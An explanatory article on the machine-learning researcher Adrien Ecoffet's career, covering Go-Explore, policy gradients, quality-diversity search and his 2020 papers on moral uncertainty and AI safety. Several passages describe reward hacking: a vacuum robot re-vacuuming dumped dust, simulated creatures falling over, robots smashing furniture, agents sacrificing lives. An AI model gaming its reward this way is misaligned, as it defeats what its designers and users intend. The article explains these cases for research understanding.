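# Adrien Ecoffet: career and research, from Uber AI Labs to OpenAI's Superalignment team

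## Education, early jobs and the research group at Uber

Adrien Ecoffet is a machine-learning researcher best known for Go-Explore, an algorithm that set records in 2018 on two Atari games in which points are very rare. Ecoffet led that work at Uber AI Labs, Uber's research arm, and wrote two papers on machine ethics and AI safety there in 2020. They then moved to OpenAI, where they worked on agents that learned to play Minecraft from online videos (2022) and co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from the Superalignment team. OpenAI had set up that team in July 2023 to work on aligning AI systems smarter than humans. ML Anthology's bibliography page for Ecoffet lists five co-authored conference papers from 2020 to 2024. Ecoffet is first author on one of them, the 2021 paper *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*.

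Most of this work is in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is at each moment in some state $s$ (its position and sensor readings) and takes some action $a$, such as turning left. Its designer rewards the results, for instance with one point for each gram of dust that goes into the bag. The robot's policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and is often a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones, so the total is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ just below 1.

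The robot could also earn points by tipping its bag out on the carpet and vacuuming up the same dust again. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way its designer did not intend. The owner wanted a clean floor, and grams of dust were only a stand-in for that. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Two of Ecoffet's future co-authors, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, were familiar with reward hacking from their own field, in which programs improve by a process like natural selection. With many other researchers, they compiled *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about such programs. In one, a researcher bred simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but they evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over.

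A reward can also give the agent too little information. If the vacuum cleaner earns its only point when the whole house is clean, random driving will almost never earn it, and the robot has nothing to learn from. Tasks like this are called hard-exploration problems because their rewards are so rare or misleading that random trial and error almost never finds them. Adding rewards can make exploration even harder. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Its designers sensibly add a penalty for damage to the robot. But early on, exploring is far more likely to cause damage than to find a survivor, so the robot may learn not to explore at all. This differs from reward hacking, because a robot that stays put also misses most of the available reward.

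### Education and early jobs

Ecoffet came to research from software engineering. *Adrien Ecoffet*, a profile in The Org's online directory of companies and their staff, outlines their early career. It is undated but was written after Ecoffet moved to OpenAI. According to the profile, Ecoffet studied computer engineering at EPITECH, a French computing school, from 2009 to 2013, spent a semester of 2013 as an exchange student at the University of California, San Diego, and did engineering internships at Asobo Studio, a French video-game developer, and at a company called Wopata.

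They then worked at Quora, the question-and-answer website, first as a software engineer on products and machine learning, then as a staff machine learning engineer. The Org credits them with several core parts of Quora's advertising system and with products related to search. In 2018 Ecoffet completed a master's degree in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The profile lists no doctorate. By November 2018 they were a research scientist at Uber AI Labs.

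Ecoffet was probably also writing about RL for other engineers. Interactive Intelligence's *Readings*, a list of material that a group of developers had learned from, includes an article on the mathematics of policy gradients by "Adrien Lucas Ecoffet", who, judging by the name, is probably the same person. Judging by its subject, the article is likely to be *An Intuitive Explanation of Policy Gradient*, an undated tutorial that one website reproduces without an author's name. The tutorial is still worth following because much of modern RL relies on the method it explains.

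Policy gradient methods improve the policy directly, by changing its weights $\theta$ a little at a time. The tutorial opens with the complaint that other introductions give a formula containing a logarithm and never explain what it is for. Its own derivation starts with the easy case where the designer already knows the best action $a^*$. Training could then push the weights in the direction that makes $a^*$ more probable, which is the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a^*|s)$. In practice nobody knows the best action, so the algorithm pushes toward every action it tries, in proportion to $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

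This has a flaw. The agent picks its actions with the same policy it is training, so an action that starts out probable gets more pushes than it deserves. In the tutorial's toy example there are three actions, worth 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and the worst of them wins because it began with a much higher probability than the others. The cure is to divide each push by the probability of the action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \hat{Q}(s,a) \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}$$

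Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. An action that is four times as probable now gets four times as many pushes, each a quarter of the size, and in the toy example the best action wins. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so the fraction equals $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$, which is where the logarithm comes from.

The tutorial also covers a common refinement, which is to subtract the value the agent can expect in that state anyway. If three actions are worth 100, 101 and 102 points, nearly all of each push is the same for all three and doesn't help identify the best one. The subtraction leaves only the differences. In the one test shown, learning took 48 iterations with the refinement and 30 without it, and the variance it was supposed to reduce barely changed. The author reports this result and asks readers to trust that the refinement helps on larger problems.

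The formula also shows why rare rewards make learning so difficult. If every attempt ends with zero points, the estimate $\hat{Q}$ is zero for every action, so every update is zero and the weights never change.

### Uber AI Labs

Uber started AI Labs in December 2016 by buying Geometric Intelligence, a small start-up whose founders included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Kenneth Stanley, a specialist in evolutionary algorithms. Uber wanted better machine learning for its own business, and the lab combined applied work with basic research that it published openly. The applied work included Pyro, a free programming language for building statistical models. The people who became Ecoffet's closest collaborators did basic research, and much of what they published was about video games, mazes and simulated robots.

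For example, in *Deep Neuroevolution*, which came out about a year before Go-Explore, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), including Lehman, Stanley and Clune, trained game-playing networks without gradients. Their genetic algorithm starts with a population of networks with random weights and lets each one play. It keeps the highest scorers, copies them with small random changes to the weights, and repeats the process with the copies. According to Uber, this simple procedure could train networks with over four million weights to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and on many games it did better than well-known RL algorithms of the time. The result surprised the researchers, since random changes to millions of weights seem unlikely to improve a network.

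Uber justified the work in general terms, by its mission of "developing safer and more reliable transportation solutions". Ecoffet, Lehman, Stanley and Clune announced their algorithm in a 2018 blog post, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. They expected it to help teams at Uber, especially with robotics, because engineers often train robots in simulators that work much like a video game. They did not name an Uber product that would use it.

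### The collaborators and their ideas

Stanley had been an associate professor at the University of Central Florida, and Lehman, his former doctoral student, an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen. Together they had invented novelty search, a method that ignores the goal altogether and rewards a program for doing something that no earlier program has done. To run it, a researcher first chooses a way to describe behavior. For a robot in a maze, this could be the place where the robot ends up. The algorithm keeps a record of past behaviors and scores each new one, $x$, by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

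$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i)$$

If only a wall separates a dead end in the maze from the exit, a search that rewards closeness to the exit will drive robots into the dead end and keep them there, since any way out leads through places with a lower score. Under novelty search, the first robot to reach the dead end scores well, but the hundredth gets almost nothing. The search moves on to places no robot has been, eventually including the exit.

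Stanley and Lehman turned this into a general argument in their popular book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argued that ambitious goals depend on stepping stones, earlier discoveries that make the next one possible, and that these usually look nothing like the goal. One of their examples comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. Stanley bred a picture of a car there from another user's picture of an alien face. Somebody who had set out to breed a car and kept only the pictures most like one would have thrown the alien face away. Stanley and Lehman therefore recommended collecting whatever is new and interesting and seeing where it leads. Researchers call this open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and varied results instead of optimizing one fixed goal.

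Stanley and Lehman's argument applies to ambitious goals. They accepted that aiming directly works for modest ones, where each step toward the goal does bring it closer. A more serious difficulty is that novelty depends on how the researcher describes behavior. If the description is coarse, such as the robot's final position in a small maze, the robot can do only a limited number of new things, and one of them is reaching the exit. But a very detailed description could let the search collect trivial variations forever, such as the same walk with one extra twitch.

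Clune studied philosophy before taking a doctorate in computer science, taught at the University of Wyoming, and was a founding member of Uber AI Labs. His main contribution was a way to keep variety without giving up quality. In 2015 he and the French roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret published MAP-Elites, an algorithm that stores the solutions it finds in a grid. For a walking robot, the axes of the grid might be how much the robot uses each leg, and each cell holds the fastest gait found so far for that combination. The algorithm picks a stored gait at random, changes it slightly, tests it, and puts the new gait in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower one. A hopping gait therefore competes only with other hopping gaits, so it can survive long enough to lead to something better.

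The finished archive is also useful in itself. In 2015, Clune, Mouret and two colleagues showed that a six-legged robot with a damaged leg could search such an archive for a gait that still worked and walk again within about two minutes.

Methods of this kind are called quality diversity algorithms. In the 2018 announcement, Ecoffet and the other three described Go-Explore as an enhanced quality diversity algorithm based on MAP-Elites, and said the idea of exploring from an archive of stepping stones came from the same family. Stanley and Clune were the project's co-senior authors.

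Joost Huizinga did not co-write the announcement, but he is listed second, after Ecoffet, on the full 2019 paper. He had earned his doctorate in Clune's group at Wyoming, where he worked on evolving neural networks, including how they develop separate modules for separate tasks. Huizinga and Clune were also Ecoffet's co-authors on the Minecraft paper that OpenAI published in 2022, so part of this collaboration continued after their time at Uber.

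ML Anthology also lists Ecoffet on a 2020 paper, *Estimating Q(s,s')*, with first author Ashley Edwards and eight others, none of them from the Go-Explore team. The usual $Q(s,a)$ measures how good it is to take a given action in the current state, whereas the paper's $Q(s,s')$ measures how good it is to get from the current state to a particular next state and act as well as possible from there. For the vacuum cleaner, that would be the value of getting from one spot on the carpet to the next, however its wheels have to turn.

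## Go-Explore: learning to play games with rare rewards

Go-Explore began with two 1980s Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Researchers often test reinforcement learning (RL) on Atari games because they vary widely and a program can play them millions of times. By 2018, RL algorithms beat the average human player at most of these games, but Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall were still among the hardest.

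In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through tombs full of enemies. Its rewards are sparse, meaning that an agent must complete long chains of steps, such as collecting an item that unlocks a room, before it earns any points. Ordinary RL algorithms usually failed to leave the first room. Pitfall's rewards are even sparser, with 32 treasures in 255 rooms. They are also deceptive, because chasing reward in the short term leads away from a high score. An agent loses a few points when it runs into an enemy, and the treasures are too hard to find by luck, so most algorithms learned to stand still.

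Researchers had tried to fix this with intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best algorithm of this kind in 2018, OpenAI's Random Network Distillation, averaged 11,347 points in Montezuma's Revenge. No algorithm of this kind had scored above zero in Pitfall under the usual test conditions.

### Detachment and derailment

In their 2018 announcement, Ecoffet, Lehman, Stanley and Clune blamed much of this on detachment, which happens when an algorithm loses track of promising places it has already found. They imagined an agent that stands between the entrances to two mazes and gets bonuses for reaching new places. It explores about half of the West maze, then a few random actions happen to take it into the East maze, which it explores to the end. It never goes back to finish the West maze because the corridors leading to the unexplored half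 no longer give a bonus. The network has probably also forgotten the way there, since neural networks tend to lose old skills as they train on new ones.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) considers letting the bonuses grow back after a while, but the agent could then repeat the same pattern forever. The paper also describes a second fault, derailment, in which the agent fails to get back to a place because the randomness that lets it explore also throws it off course. If a distant room takes 100 correct actions in a row to reach, and one action in twenty goes wrong at random, the agent arrives with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. With less randomness it would arrive more often, but it would hardly explore once it got there.

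### How the algorithm works

Go-Explore avoids detachment by keeping a list of the places it has found, and it avoids derailment by returning to one of them before it starts exploring.

A game can produce too many different screens to list, so the algorithm first groups similar ones into cells. It shrinks each frame to a tiny grayscale picture, which in the 2018 version was 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and puts frames with the same picture in the same cell. If the pictures are too detailed, nearly every frame becomes its own cell and the list of cells grows unmanageably long, but if they are too coarse, all frames fall into one cell and none count as new.

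The 2018 version used fixed settings, but the 2021 version adjusts them as it plays. It takes a sample of recent frames, tries out different widths, heights and numbers of shades, and keeps the combination with the highest value of

$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{|n/T - 1| + 1}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells the settings produce, $T$ is a target number, and $p_i$ is the share of the sampled frames in cell $i$. $H$ equals 1 when the frames are spread evenly over the cells and is near 0 when almost all are in one cell. The denominator is smallest when $n$ equals $T$.

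For each cell, the archive stores a saved game, the score so far and the actions that led there. It begins with only the start of the game. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, with a weight of $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that visited the cell. A cell with 3 visits is ten times as likely to come up as one with 399.
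2. It returns to that cell by loading the saved game. On the first level of Montezuma's Revenge this was 45 times faster than replaying the actions from the start.
3. It explores by taking 100 random actions. Each has a 95% chance of repeating the one before, so that Panama Joe keeps going in one direction for a while instead of jittering on the spot.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score or in fewer steps, it replaces the old route with the new one.

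In the two-maze example, the halfway point of the West maze would stay in the archive, and the algorithm would eventually pick it again. No part of this process uses a neural network.

The result is a list of button presses that earns a high score only if the game reacts exactly the same way every time. A second phase, which the researchers call robustification, uses such lists to train a policy that can handle variation in the game. It uses a method that Tim Salimans and Richard Chen had developed for learning from a recording of a human player. The agent starts just before the end of a recording and trains with ordinary RL until it does at least as well as the recording from there. The starting point then moves back a little at a time until it reaches the beginning. At each stage the next reward is close by, so the agent doesn't have to find it from scratch. The researchers add randomness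 to the game during this phase, and the finished network plays from the pixels on the screen.

### The dispute over determinism

In its first results, in November 2018, Go-Explore averaged 35,410 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about three times the previous best and slightly above the 34,900 of human experts. A second version used knowledge of the game, defining cells by Panama Joe's position, the room and level he was in, and the keys he held, which simple code read off the screen. It averaged 469,209 points, and its best runs passed two million. In Pitfall, the version without game knowledge visited 22 rooms and found no treasure, probably because many rooms look identical and so shared the same cells. The version that used position and room number averaged more than 21,000 points.

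The announcement's title said that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge, and other researchers quickly objected. Julian Togelius, who studies AI for games, told The Register (*Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest*, 2018) that the method "throws the whole RL problem overboard and decides to simply search instead". It could search this way because the game is deterministic (the same actions always have the same results) and a program can reset it to any saved moment. Togelius thought the method might still suit warehouse robots if the warehouse's layout never changed. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI added that the real world, unlike a simulator, keeps changing while a robot works out its next move.

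The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan made the most detailed criticism, in the blog post *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*. Irpan liked the reasoning about the two mazes but thought the comparison with earlier algorithms was unfair, partly because they had been tested differently. Since Atari games are deterministic, an agent can do well by memorizing button presses. To prevent this, researchers had long started each game with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, and the Uber team did the same. But Random Network Distillation had been tested with sticky actions, a harder condition in which the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of its new choice, 25% of the time in the standard setting.

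Irpan cared more about training, because both phases of Go-Explore depended on starting from saved games. In simulated robot tasks, other researchers had found that a wider range of starting positions often helped more than a better algorithm did. Irpan also doubted that researchers could always add randomness afterwards. For example, an archer might have to choose between a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a large one worth 50. Without wind, the best plan is to aim at the tiny one. An archer who has learned to copy that plan will keep missing if the wind picks up, when the large one would be the better choice.

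The Uber team replied in two notes added to the announcement on December 3 and 12. They had not known that the field was moving to sticky actions. They first tested their existing networks with sticky actions, then retrained the networks with sticky actions in the second phase and tested them again. The table shows the average scores, along with those from the 2021 paper.

| Version | Random element | Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, with game knowledge | Pitfall, with game knowledge |
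|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Idle moves | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| December 3, 2018 | Sticky actions in the test only | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| December 12, 2018 | Sticky actions in the second phase and the test | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| 2021, loading saved games | Sticky actions in the second phase and the test | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, returning by policy | Sticky actions throughout | not tested | 97,728 | 20,093 |

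The retraining dealt with the complaint about sticky actions. The version without game knowledge lost less than 5% of its November score, and the version with game knowledge lost 40% but still scored far higher than any earlier algorithm.

The team defended its training method by arguing that if engineers can use a simulator to produce a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster, they have no reason to care whether its early training was deterministic. But the team accepted that some robots must learn directly in the real world, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases. It also acknowledged that Random Network Distillation still held the record when training had to include randomness. This is a good defense wherever a faithful simulator exists, but it does not answer the point about the archer.

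### Returning by a learned policy

The 2021 paper describes a very similar problem. A robot has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. If the algorithm can save its progress after every lucky step, it will eventually find a way straight through the traffic. That route is shorter, so it replaces the overpass route in the archive. But the traffic is different every time, and there may be no policy that can follow the shorter route safely. Ecoffet and colleagues say this was not a major obstacle in their experiments but could be in other tasks.

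Their solution was a version that never loads a saved game. It trains a network with the policy $\pi(a|s,g)$, where $g$ is the cell the agent should go to. Distant cells were too hard to reach directly, so the algorithm looks up the best route to the chosen cell and gives the agent the cells along it as goals to reach in turn. The agent earns 1 point for reaching each of these and 3 for the last, in addition to rewards from the game. If the agent gets stuck, the algorithm gradually makes its actions more random. Adding randomness only where the agent needs it limits derailment. In the highway example, the agent would have to get through new traffic on every attempt, so it would be much more likely to learn to use the overpass.

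Once the agent arrives, it randomly chooses whether to explore by taking random actions, as before, or by using its policy to head for further cells, including neighboring ones not yet in the archive. By the end of training, the policy had found about four times as many new cells as random actions had. A network that has learned to get past one obstacle can use the same skill on the next, rather than having to get past each one by chance.

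Irpan had written that a solution with sticky actions throughout training and no control over the starting state would be worth paying attention to. This version met both conditions and scored far higher than any earlier algorithm tested with sticky actions. But the team tried it only on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and only with game knowledge. It also scored much lower than the version that loads saved games, so Togelius and Irpan were right that resetting the game gave a large advantage.

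### The *Nature* paper and Agent57

Ecoffet was the first author of the 2019 paper on Go-Explore, and the *Nature* paper credits Ecoffet and Huizinga with equal contributions. In 2018, The Register described Clune, a senior research manager at the lab, as the project's leader. The two accounts are compatible because the first author of a machine-learning paper usually does most of the research under a senior author's supervision.

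With game knowledge, the 2021 version of Go-Explore averaged more than the human world record of 1.2 million points in Montezuma's Revenge. Only the standard time limit kept its score from going higher. When the researchers removed the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points, in games that would last about 58 hours at normal speed. In Pitfall, Go-Explore came close to the maximum score of 112,000.

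The results without game knowledge are a better test of whether the method is general. The researchers trained networks for eleven games that were either known for hard exploration or still beyond earlier algorithms. The networks beat the average human score in all eleven, and the best earlier algorithm in all but Freeway, where both reached the maximum. In Pitfall, where the 2018 version had found nothing without game knowledge, the new version scored 6,954 points, just above the human average of 6,463. The first phase alone found routes with better than human scores in all 55 games tried, but the researchers judged that training networks for the other 44, which existing algorithms already played well, would take too much computation.

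In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 also beat human scores on the whole Atari benchmark, but in a very different way. It kept intrinsic motivation, but estimated the value of actions under many different balances between the bonus and the game's own score, and learned which balance worked best in each game. In a comparison by Ecoffet and colleagues, Go-Explore scored higher in seven of the eleven games. It scored 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge to Agent57's 9,352, but in Pitfall Agent57 scored 18,756 to Go-Explore's 6,954. The test conditions differed too much to say which was better. Go-Explore faced sticky actions and Agent57 did not, but Go-Explore could load saved games. Go-Explore also used about 30 billion frames of play for most games, compared with Agent57's 100 billion, though that count leaves out the frames it skipped by loading saves.

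### The robot arm and reward hacking

The *Nature* paper also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only when the object reached the right shelf. PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, found no rewards in a billion frames. A version of PPO with intrinsic motivation also found none in two billion frames, even though it used the same cells as Go-Explore. This version discovered how to grasp the object but rarely did so again, which looks like derailment. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames, and 198 of the 200 training runs that followed produced a reliable policy. The cells in this experiment relied on information from inside the simulator, such as the gripper's position, so a real robot would need cameras or other sensors to supply it.

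The paper gives reward hacking as one reason to want algorithms that can learn from such simple rewards. Its example is a household robot looking for the coffee machine. A reward for arriving is sparse, and a reward for getting closer might lead the robot into a dead end. According to the paper, attempts to write more detailed rewards are also a common cause of reward hacking. For example, the robot might knock over furniture or drive through a wall to reach the machine. If the robot could learn from the reward for arriving alone, the designer would not need to add more detailed ones.

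This would help with only part of the problem. A robot that knocks over a chair on the way to the coffee machine still gets there and receives its reward. Similarly, losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't lower the score, so in the paper's experiments the version that returned by policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or back to a room's entrance more quickly. The paper does not call this reward hacking. It mentions the behavior because a bug in the Atari software keeps a player on their last life from reaching the next level, and the researchers got around the bug by ending each game at the first death.

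### Later versions

The 2018 announcement suggested that harder problems would need a better way to group situations into cells and a smarter way to choose actions than at random. Other researchers have since replaced the shrunken pictures with descriptions learned by a neural network, and found that this version explored their test environments better than the original.

Clune later developed Intelligent Go-Explore with Cong Lu and Shengran Hu, and they presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. It keeps the archive but uses a language model to decide which saved situation to return to, what to try there, and whether the result is interesting enough to save. In a text adventure, for example, the model can recognize that finding a key is important, which a count of past visits would not show.

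## Two papers of 2020 on machine ethics and AI safety

Ecoffet's earliest documented research on AI safety, apart from remarks on reward hacking in the Go-Explore work, is in two first-author papers from June 2020. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) asked how an agent should act when nobody is sure which theory of ethics is right. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether researchers could keep control of open-ended search. By the time Ecoffet presented the moral-uncertainty paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2021, both authors had moved from Uber to OpenAI.

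### Why the theories' scores don't add up

Moral uncertainty means dividing one's belief among several ethical theories. Ecoffet and Lehman used simple versions of two, utilitarianism and deontology, the latter of which bases right and wrong on rules. In their utilitarianism, every person harmed counts equally, however the harm comes about, while in their deontology only harm that the agent actively causes counts.

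Utilitarianism and deontology conflict in the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to hit $X$ people, and the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will hit one bystander. Switching scores $-1$ under both theories. Doing nothing scores $-X$ under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology.

The agent has a credence $C_i$ in each theory, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and the credences add up to 1. The obvious approach is to multiply each theory's score $W_i$ by its credence, add the results, and train an ordinary RL agent on the total:

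$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i \, W_i(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness. It works if all the theories use the same units, but a utilitarian point here is one person harmed, while a deontological point measures how wrong it is to cause harm, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. If the deontological scores were all ten times as large, they would represent the same preferences, but the agent could act differently. With four people on the track, it would switch at any credence in deontology below 75% under the original scores, but only below 23% under the larger ones. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and found that the change of scale strongly affected the agents' behavior.

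They proposed instead that theories should have proportional say, meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses. In their more exact version, every theory gets the same voting budget and pays the same price for votes, which are then weighted by the theory's credence.

Credence scales the votes and not the budgets, which matters because scaling the budgets would let a theory gain influence by being split into variants. Suppose a vote of size $v$ costs $v^2$, and an agent has 40% credence in deontology and 60% in utilitarianism. Budgets of 0.4 and 0.6 would buy votes of 0.63 and 0.77, so utilitarianism would win. But if deontology were split into two variants that agree about trolleys, with 20% credence in each, their votes of 0.45 each would add up to 0.89. Deontology would then win, even though the agent's total credence in it was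 still 40%.

### Nash voting

In Ecoffet and Lehman's first method, Nash voting, the theories compete to determine the choice. Each theory has a voting agent, a neural network that learns by RL to maximize that theory's total score. At each step, the voting agent votes for or against every available action, and larger votes use more of a budget that has to last the whole episode. The action with the highest credence-weighted vote total wins.

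Lehman and Ecoffet's conference slides include an example. A theory with 20% credence casts 1 vote for doing nothing and 2 against switching, using 3 of its 3.5 remaining points. A theory with 80% credence casts 0.5 against doing nothing and 1 for switching, using 1.5 of its 2.1. Weighted by credence, the votes total $-0.2$ for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches. The first theory has 0.5 points left for the next decision, and the second has 0.6.

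The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Training is supposed to bring the voting agents to such an equilibrium.

### Variance voting

A voting agent can exaggerate. If its theory slightly prefers one action, it can still spend everything on that action. Variance voting prevents this by calculating the votes directly from each theory's preferences. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total score that theory $i$ expects if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the compromise policy from then on. To get the theory's vote, $v_i(s,a)$, the method subtracts the average over the $k$ available actions, $\mu_i(s)$, and divides by the theory's typical spread, $\sigma_i$:

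$$v_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)\big)^2\right]$$

The agent multiplies each theory's vote by its credence in that theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The full formula includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so its votes stay the same.

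The philosophers William MacAskill and Owen Cotton-Barratt had already argued for dividing by the spread, but for single choices between whole outcomes. An RL agent makes many small choices in a row, so Ecoffet and Lehman had to decide which choices the spread should cover. They showed, under simplifying assumptions such as a fixed sequence of states, that the formula follows from Nash voting if the voting agents must vote according to their theories' real preferences. The derivation averages the spread over all the states the agent meets, so a theory has more influence than usual when its stakes are higher than usual.

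A simplified trolley problem shows the effect. Treat it as a single decision, and let $X$ be equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. (Ecoffet and Lehman also allowed fractions, which makes little difference.) The two utilitarian scores each lie $(X-1)/2$ from their average, which gives a spread of about 2.67 over the ten cases. The deontological scores always lie 0.5 from their average, so their spread is 0.5. If $D$ is the credence in deontology, the agent switches when

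$$(1-D)\,\frac{(X-1)/2}{2.67} > D\,\frac{0.5}{0.5}$$

The agent switches if $D$ is below about 36% with four people on the track, or below about 63% with ten, so utilitarianism can prevail even when deontology is the more credible theory.

### The trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in small grid worlds. The trolley moves one square to the right at each step, and the agent diverts it by standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork. After 10 million steps of training, they ran each agent on every combination of 300 credences and 300 values of $X$ and mapped its choices.

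In the ordinary trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence decided the outcome under Nash voting regardless of the stakes, meaning the number of people on the track ($X$), because a voting agent with only one decision to make has no reason to save any of its budget. When each episode contained two trolley problems, with the second $X$ unknown in advance, the voting agents learned to save some of their budget if few people were in danger in the first. Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single decision.

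In another grid, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it toward two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores were $-1$, $-2$ and $-X$, and the deontological scores were $-4$, $-1$ and 0. Diverting the trolley was a compromise, since it scored one point lower than pushing the man under utilitarianism but three points higher under deontology. Variance voting chose this option when the credences were fairly close. Nash voting almost never did, and switched directly from pushing to doing nothing as the credences changed. The researchers suspected tactical voting, so they retrained the voting agents without information about which theory they were competing against, and the compromise then sometimes won.

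Variance voting failed when the researchers added a "doomsday" button, with a utilitarian score of $-300$ and a deontological score of $-10$. The agent never pressed it, but in many cases where it had switched before, it now did nothing. In the simplified example, the button raises the utilitarian spread from 2.67 to about 140 and the deontological spread from 0.5 to about 4.5, so utilitarian votes on the other two options shrink far more than deontological ones. With ten people on the track, the agent now switches only if credence in deontology is below about 22%, down from 63%. Nash voting did not have this problem. Removing the button from the options would help here, since both theories rank it last, but the problem would return if a third theory favored the button, even with a tiny credence.

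Ecoffet and Lehman also found a problem with Q-learning, a standard way of estimating future reward. In one grid, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. With Q-learning, the agent often lied and then did not push, which satisfied neither theory. Q-learning estimated the utilitarian value of lying as if the push would follow, but the deontological votes prevailed at the next step. The researchers fixed this by basing each estimate on what the compromise policy would actually do next.

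These maps are rough evidence. Each comes from a single training run, and Nash voting often failed to converge, in which case the researchers picked the map they thought best represented the equilibrium. The main flaws follow from how the methods work, though, so they don't depend on the exact maps.

### Arrow's theorem and the paper's limits

Ecoffet and Lehman connected these failures to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow considered two reasonable requirements for a voting system. If everyone prefers A to B, the system should not choose B, and if it chooses A over B, adding an option C should not make it choose B. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a voting system that does not use chance can meet both requirements only if it is a dictatorship, in which one predetermined voter always gets their way.

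Variance voting meets the first demand, because an option that every theory prefers always has a higher weighted sum. It therefore has to fail the second, and the doomsday button is an example. Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that Nash voting fails the first and meets the second, but did not prove it.

The agent could get around the theorem by picking a theory at random, with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and doing what that theory recommends. Ecoffet and Lehman rejected this because of cases such as an agent with 0.1% credence in a theory that is opposed to all technology and recommends shutting down the internet forever. If the agent drew a theory at every step, it would have about a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps.

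They concluded that no method is best in every respect, and that the right choice may depend on the theories and the situation. They also acknowledged that their worlds were very simple. A realistic agent would need a way to recognize injuries, lies and broken laws before it could score them. The agent also could not revise its credences from experience, although the designer could change them without retraining it.

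Ecoffet and Lehman allowed that the theories might have a common scale that is merely difficult to find, since people seem able to make trade-offs between them. Researchers could ask experts for scores, or infer a scale from the choices experts make. If that worked, the simple weighted sum would be enough, and voting would be much less necessary.

### Later work on moral uncertainty

Even on a common scale, a theory with very low credence can determine the decision if its scores are extreme enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The utilitarian scores are $-2$ for going right and $-1$ for going left. The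 deontological scores are $-1{,}000$ and $-10{,}000$, because the robot has a near-absolute duty to the person it can see. With 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology, the weighted sums are about $-12$ for going right and $-101$ for going left, so the robot goes right even though utilitarianism favors going left.

If the robot measured spreads on this one decision, variance voting would give both preferences equal strength, and utilitarianism would win by 99 to 1. Szabo and colleagues don't want to rescale the theories, because they think the difference in size is real. One of their proposals is to compare the options by their credence-weighted median scores instead of their averages. With two theories, the median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the rule ignores the stakes, as Nash voting did in the single trolley problem.

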